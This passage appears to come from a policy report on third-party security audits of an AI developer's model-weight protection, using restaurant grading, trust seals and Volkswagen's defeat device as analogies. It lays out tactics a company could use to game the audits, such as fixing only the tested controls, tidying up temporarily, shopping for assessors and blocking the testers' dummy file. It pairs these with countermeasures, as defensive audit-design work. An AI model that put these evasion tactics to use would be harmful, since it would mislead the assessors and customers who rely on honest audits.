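Once Larkfield has promised to publish its grade, it will want a good one, and the easiest way to get it may be to find out what the assessor will test and fix only that. Suppose Larkfield has ten weak controls and enough engineers to fix four before the audit. If the assessor tests the same four every year, Larkfield can fix those and pass with the other six still weak.

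If the assessor draws four of the ten controls at random after the repairs, Larkfield passes only if they are the four it repaired. There are 210 ways to choose four controls from ten, so its chance of passing is 1 in 210.

| Controls repaired, out of ten | Chance of passing if Larkfield knows which four the assessor will test | Chance of passing a random four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 7% |
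| 8 | 100% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Under a pass-or-fail rule, though, a developer that can afford only four repairs may decide not to make them, since they raise its chance of passing only from zero to half a per cent. The assessor can avoid this by reporting how many of the four tested controls worked. Larkfield's score would then average 40 per cent over many draws, which is the true share of its controls that work, and each further repair would raise the average by ten points. A single draw is still a rough measure, since Larkfield would score at least three out of four about 12 per cent of the time.

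### Moving effort, tidying up and shopping around

Preparing for a test can leave a developer with some lasting improvement, a temporary one or none at all.

If the assessor always examines the API gateway, Larkfield might move engineers from the backup system to the gateway. The gateway does get stronger, but Larkfield as a whole may become easier to steal from, because a thief can get in through the backups.

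Larkfield could also fix problems only for the audit period. It could delete the Heron checkpoint from its research cluster in December, before the evidence period opens on 1 January, and let engineers put it back in July. The assessor's report would then be misleading about the rest of the year, even though it accurately described those six months. This is especially easy to do for a SOC 2 Type I report because it covers a single date.

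Larkfield could instead leave its security unchanged and look for a lenient assessor or an easy scope, just as the Gujarat factories could look for a lenient auditor when they picked and paid their own. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Developers could use this influence for all of these tactics, but nobody has measured how often they do.

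### Higher scores in Los Angeles

Restaurant inspectors have dealt with similar behaviour for decades. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County, where a television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens in November 1997. Two months later the county began assigning every restaurant a letter grade at its next inspection, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display it. Inspectors had already been visiting the restaurants, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

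Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Requiring restaurants to display their grades raised the average score by 4.4 points out of 100. Revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. But scores now clustered at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, so at least some of the higher scores came from more lenient grading.

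To find out whether the food had become safer, they looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors can't adjust. Admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by 20 per cent. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) attribute this fall largely to a salmonella outbreak. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that admissions had been falling since a peak in 1994, well before grading began. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect".

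In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen compared with the rest of California, but accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Los Angeles therefore provides good evidence that public grades raised scores, but much weaker evidence that they made anyone safer.

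### Inflated grades in San Diego, unreliable ones in New York

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten other places. In San Diego, 99.9 per cent of graded restaurants had an A. An A required a score of at least 90, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 while two scored 89. Restaurants that scored below 90 could pay $142 an hour for another inspection, and half of them were back above it within a week. The numerical scores still had some predictive value, as a restaurant's score explained about a quarter of the variation in its next one.

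In New York, by contrast, grades varied, but a restaurant's score explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in its next one. Points count against a restaurant there, with fewer than 14 earning an A and 28 or more a C. Before grading began, the city's comptroller had found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50, even though the city was supposed to assign inspectors at random. If restaurants had been free to choose their inspectors, they could have improved their grades by picking lenient ones instead of improving their hygiene.

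There are also signs that restaurants tidied up for inspections they expected. A New York restaurant that missed an A at an unannounced inspection was inspected again about a month later, and only the second inspection counted towards its grade. Before grading began, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13, the most points allowed for an A, and 1,416 with 14. Scores bunched at 13 much more sharply at the repeat inspections, which restaurants were expecting. Mamoun's Falafel, a shop in Greenwich Village, got 59 points at a surprise inspection, 5 at the repeat, and 16 at the next surprise inspection.

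Luck could explain much of this. The city cited as progress the 38 per cent of restaurants in the B range that got an A on the repeat visit, but Ho points out that 39 per cent of all restaurants got an A on the first visit. With scores this erratic, many restaurants would get an A on a second inspection even if they were no cleaner.

Several pizzerias, a bagel shop and a Dunkin' Donuts branch reportedly avoided the test altogether by registering as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city doesn't grade.

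Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness in New York, but he had only about 18 months of data from after grading began. A later study by Firestone and Hedberg covered a longer period. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), they found that Salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state from 2011 to 2015, compared with the five years before. This is some evidence of a real improvement. But the study compares one city with its surroundings before and after a change, as the Los Angeles study did, so a badly timed outbreak could distort its result too.

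### Trust seals and Volkswagen's diesels

In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal certifying their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against SiteAdvisor, a service that ran its own tests, such as giving a site an email address and counting the spam that followed. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

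Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide gained the most from a seal and were therefore the most eager to buy one. This happened only because the TRUSTe seal was easy to get. He didn't find the same pattern for a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more carefully. A customer who treated the TRUSTe seal as a good sign would have been wrong on average, though Edelman's comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse.

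An AI developer with weak security has a reason to want a badge that is easy to earn. The Cloud Security Alliance scores questionnaires automatically and allows up to ten attempts a year for one fee, so a company can repeatedly improve the wording of its answers without changing its servers.

A company that knows exactly how its product will be tested can design it to comply only during the test, as Volkswagen did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test from the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. The software kept the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal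 charges in the United States in 2017.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with onboard measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The Volkswagens' good laboratory scores reflected no improvement, and testers could have repeated the laboratory test for years without discovering this.

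A dishonest engineer at Larkfield could also add a rule that blocks any file with the name or fingerprint of the dummy file that testers try to steal. This would stop every attempt in the audit but would not protect the real weights. The assessor can guard against this by using several dummy files, changing their names and contents between attempts, and sending some out in pieces.

### Surprise and random scope

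Unannounced tests mainly prevent a developer from tidying up beforehand. The assessor and Larkfield could agree on a six-month window and let the assessor start on any day in it, but the few senior people who have to know about the test could still warn their colleagues. Surprise also costs money, because the assessor has to keep a team available and the engineers it needs to question may be on holiday. Surprise isn't necessary for anything that leaves a record. Larkfield's scope statement lets the assessor compare system settings on three past dates it chooses, and Larkfield can't tidy up past settings without falsifying the records.

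A developer can't work only on the tested controls if the assessor picks them at random. Sampling also makes it affordable to audit against a long standard. At half a day each, testing a random 30 of RAND's 262 proposed SL3 controls would take 15 working days instead of 131. If Larkfield had 236 of the 262 working (about 90 per cent), it would have less than a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30 tests. The assessor still needs people who can test any of the 262, so the team would cost more than one would expect for 15 days' work.

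A purely random draw may leave out the control that matters most. In the example with ten controls, the assessor could always test the two that govern copying of the weights and draw two more from the other eight. If Larkfield repaired those two and any two others, its chance of passing would rise from one in 210 to one in 28. That increase seems acceptable because someone would always check who can copy the weights.

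If Larkfield leaves an eleventh control off the list, the draw can never pick it, so the assessor has to check that the list is complete before using it. Neither side should be able to influence the draw, and it should happen after the repairs. If Larkfield learned the result a month early, it would again repair only the four controls it needs. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. This also makes it harder for a developer to predict what will be tested, though the developer may fairly ask for a limit on the extra cost.

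### New assessors and second looks

An assessor who returns every year may grow friendly with the staff or stop looking in places that were fine last time. Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories and found that auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations. Rotating assessors brings in people without those ties or assumptions, but each newcomer has to spend weeks learning the systems, and more people learn where the weaknesses are.

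Rotating assessors also makes grades harder to compare. Trail of Bits and NCC often rated the same WhatsApp flaws differently, so if Larkfield's grade rose from 2 to 3 in the year it changed assessors, readers couldn't tell whether its security had improved. The old and new assessors could both grade a few of the same controls that year to show how much of the difference came from the assessor.

If the developer picks each new assessor, rotation could make matters worse by giving the developer regular chances to find a lenient one. A single three-year contract with no renewal would give the assessor less reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. So few qualified people are available that about a year for the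 lead assessor may be the longest cooling-off period the field can manage at present.

A second audit team can catch a first team that was careless or too lenient, but re-checks deter only the behaviour they can detect. According to Jin and Leslie, Los Angeles sent officials on random follow-up visits to restaurants to check for bribery and manipulated inspection scores, and scores still bunched at 90, the minimum for an A. An inspector who ignores one greasy shelf so that a restaurant keeps its A is hard to catch a week later.

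Random re-checks differ from re-checks that a developer can request because it dislikes its grade. Ho found that restaurant grading in New York drew inspectors away from the most dangerous restaurants to settle the grades of safer ones. Skilled security assessors are scarcer than restaurant inspectors, so a developer that wants a new grade should have to show that it has fixed a problem or that the assessor made a factual mistake.

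### Outcomes and the public record

If auditors test whether a dummy file can leave Larkfield's network, rather than check that the two-person rule exists, it is harder for Larkfield to pass the audit on paperwork alone. But this test takes more skilled labour and carries some risk to live systems.

Theft of the weights is the most important outcome, but it is too rare to base grades on. Foodborne illness is far more common, yet when Ho and colleagues planned a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied too much by chance for the trial to reliably detect even a 20 per cent fall. An assessor can instead use more frequent outcomes, such as whether a dummy file left the network, how long the defenders took to notice, and how many copies of the weights were not listed in the inventory.

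Publishing the scope and the past results makes shopping around easier to spot. Suppose Larkfield got a 2 in 2027 for the protection of every copy of Heron's weights, and a 4 in 2028 for the API alone. Customers who saw only the 4 might think Larkfield's security had improved, but if they could see both scopes, they would ask why the 2028 audit left out the research cluster.

Larkfield could also commission three audits and publish only the best. If it announced each audit before it started, naming the assessor and the question to be answered, a missing result would be obvious. This would sacrifice some secrecy, since thieves could also learn from the scope which systems nobody examined. Larkfield could limit the damage by giving the public only the broad areas and giving large customers the detailed list.

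Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, argues that displaying letters instead of scores creates a strong incentive to manipulate results just below a threshold. If a B starts at 3.5, an assessor who arrives at 3.4 will come under pressure to find another tenth. Publishing the score with its margin of error would make that tenth matter less. Ho recommends keeping the letter but also releasing the full inspection data. In a security audit, that data could be released only after the developer had fixed the flaws.

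Staff are likely to notice pre-audit cleanup that the records don't show. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower reporting in their sketch of government-enforced standards for AI. Even without a whistleblower scheme, Larkfield's assessor can ask engineers in private what changed in the month before the audit and whether anyone plans to change it back.

### When teaching to the test is welcome

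A developer might reply that a good test should encourage preparation. People who practise for a driving test learn to drive, and if the assessor tests the right things, Larkfield will become more secure by trying to pass.

Announcing a test in advance is useful for some controls. Suppose the assessor announces a year ahead that it will measure whether hardware limits how fast data can leave the storage holding the model weights. The developer can pass honestly only by installing such a limit, and the notice gives it time to buy the equipment. The limit will probably stay in place afterwards because removing it would take work. Announcing that the assessor will inspect approval records in March is much less useful, because engineers can pass by approving each other's requests without reading them.

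The reply therefore holds when Larkfield can't pass without the protection that the test is meant to measure, and when the protection lasts after the assessor leaves. Preparing for the test also shouldn't take effort away from something more important that nobody tests. Some restaurant inspections seem to meet at least the first of these conditions. barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes a British study in which trained inspectors followed a rigorous and consistent procedure, and their hygiene scores were associated with how contaminated the food was. A kitchen that raised such a score by cleaning properly would probably serve safer food. The association might weaken if restaurants learned to raise the score in other ways.

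Security audits need a stricter standard of coverage than restaurant inspections because a thief, unlike bacteria, can seek out whatever the inspector skipped. If the assessor tests the same four of Larkfield's ten controls every year, a thief who knows which four will try the other six, so even an excellent test of those four could leave the model weights no safer.

Larkfield should therefore know in advance what the assessor expects of all ten controls, but not which ones the assessor will test. It can then prepare for the test as much as it likes, because the only reliable way to do so is to repair all ten. If it can make only four repairs this year, it should start with the controls that protect the easiest routes to the weights and accept that its grade will reflect the repairs it hasn't made.
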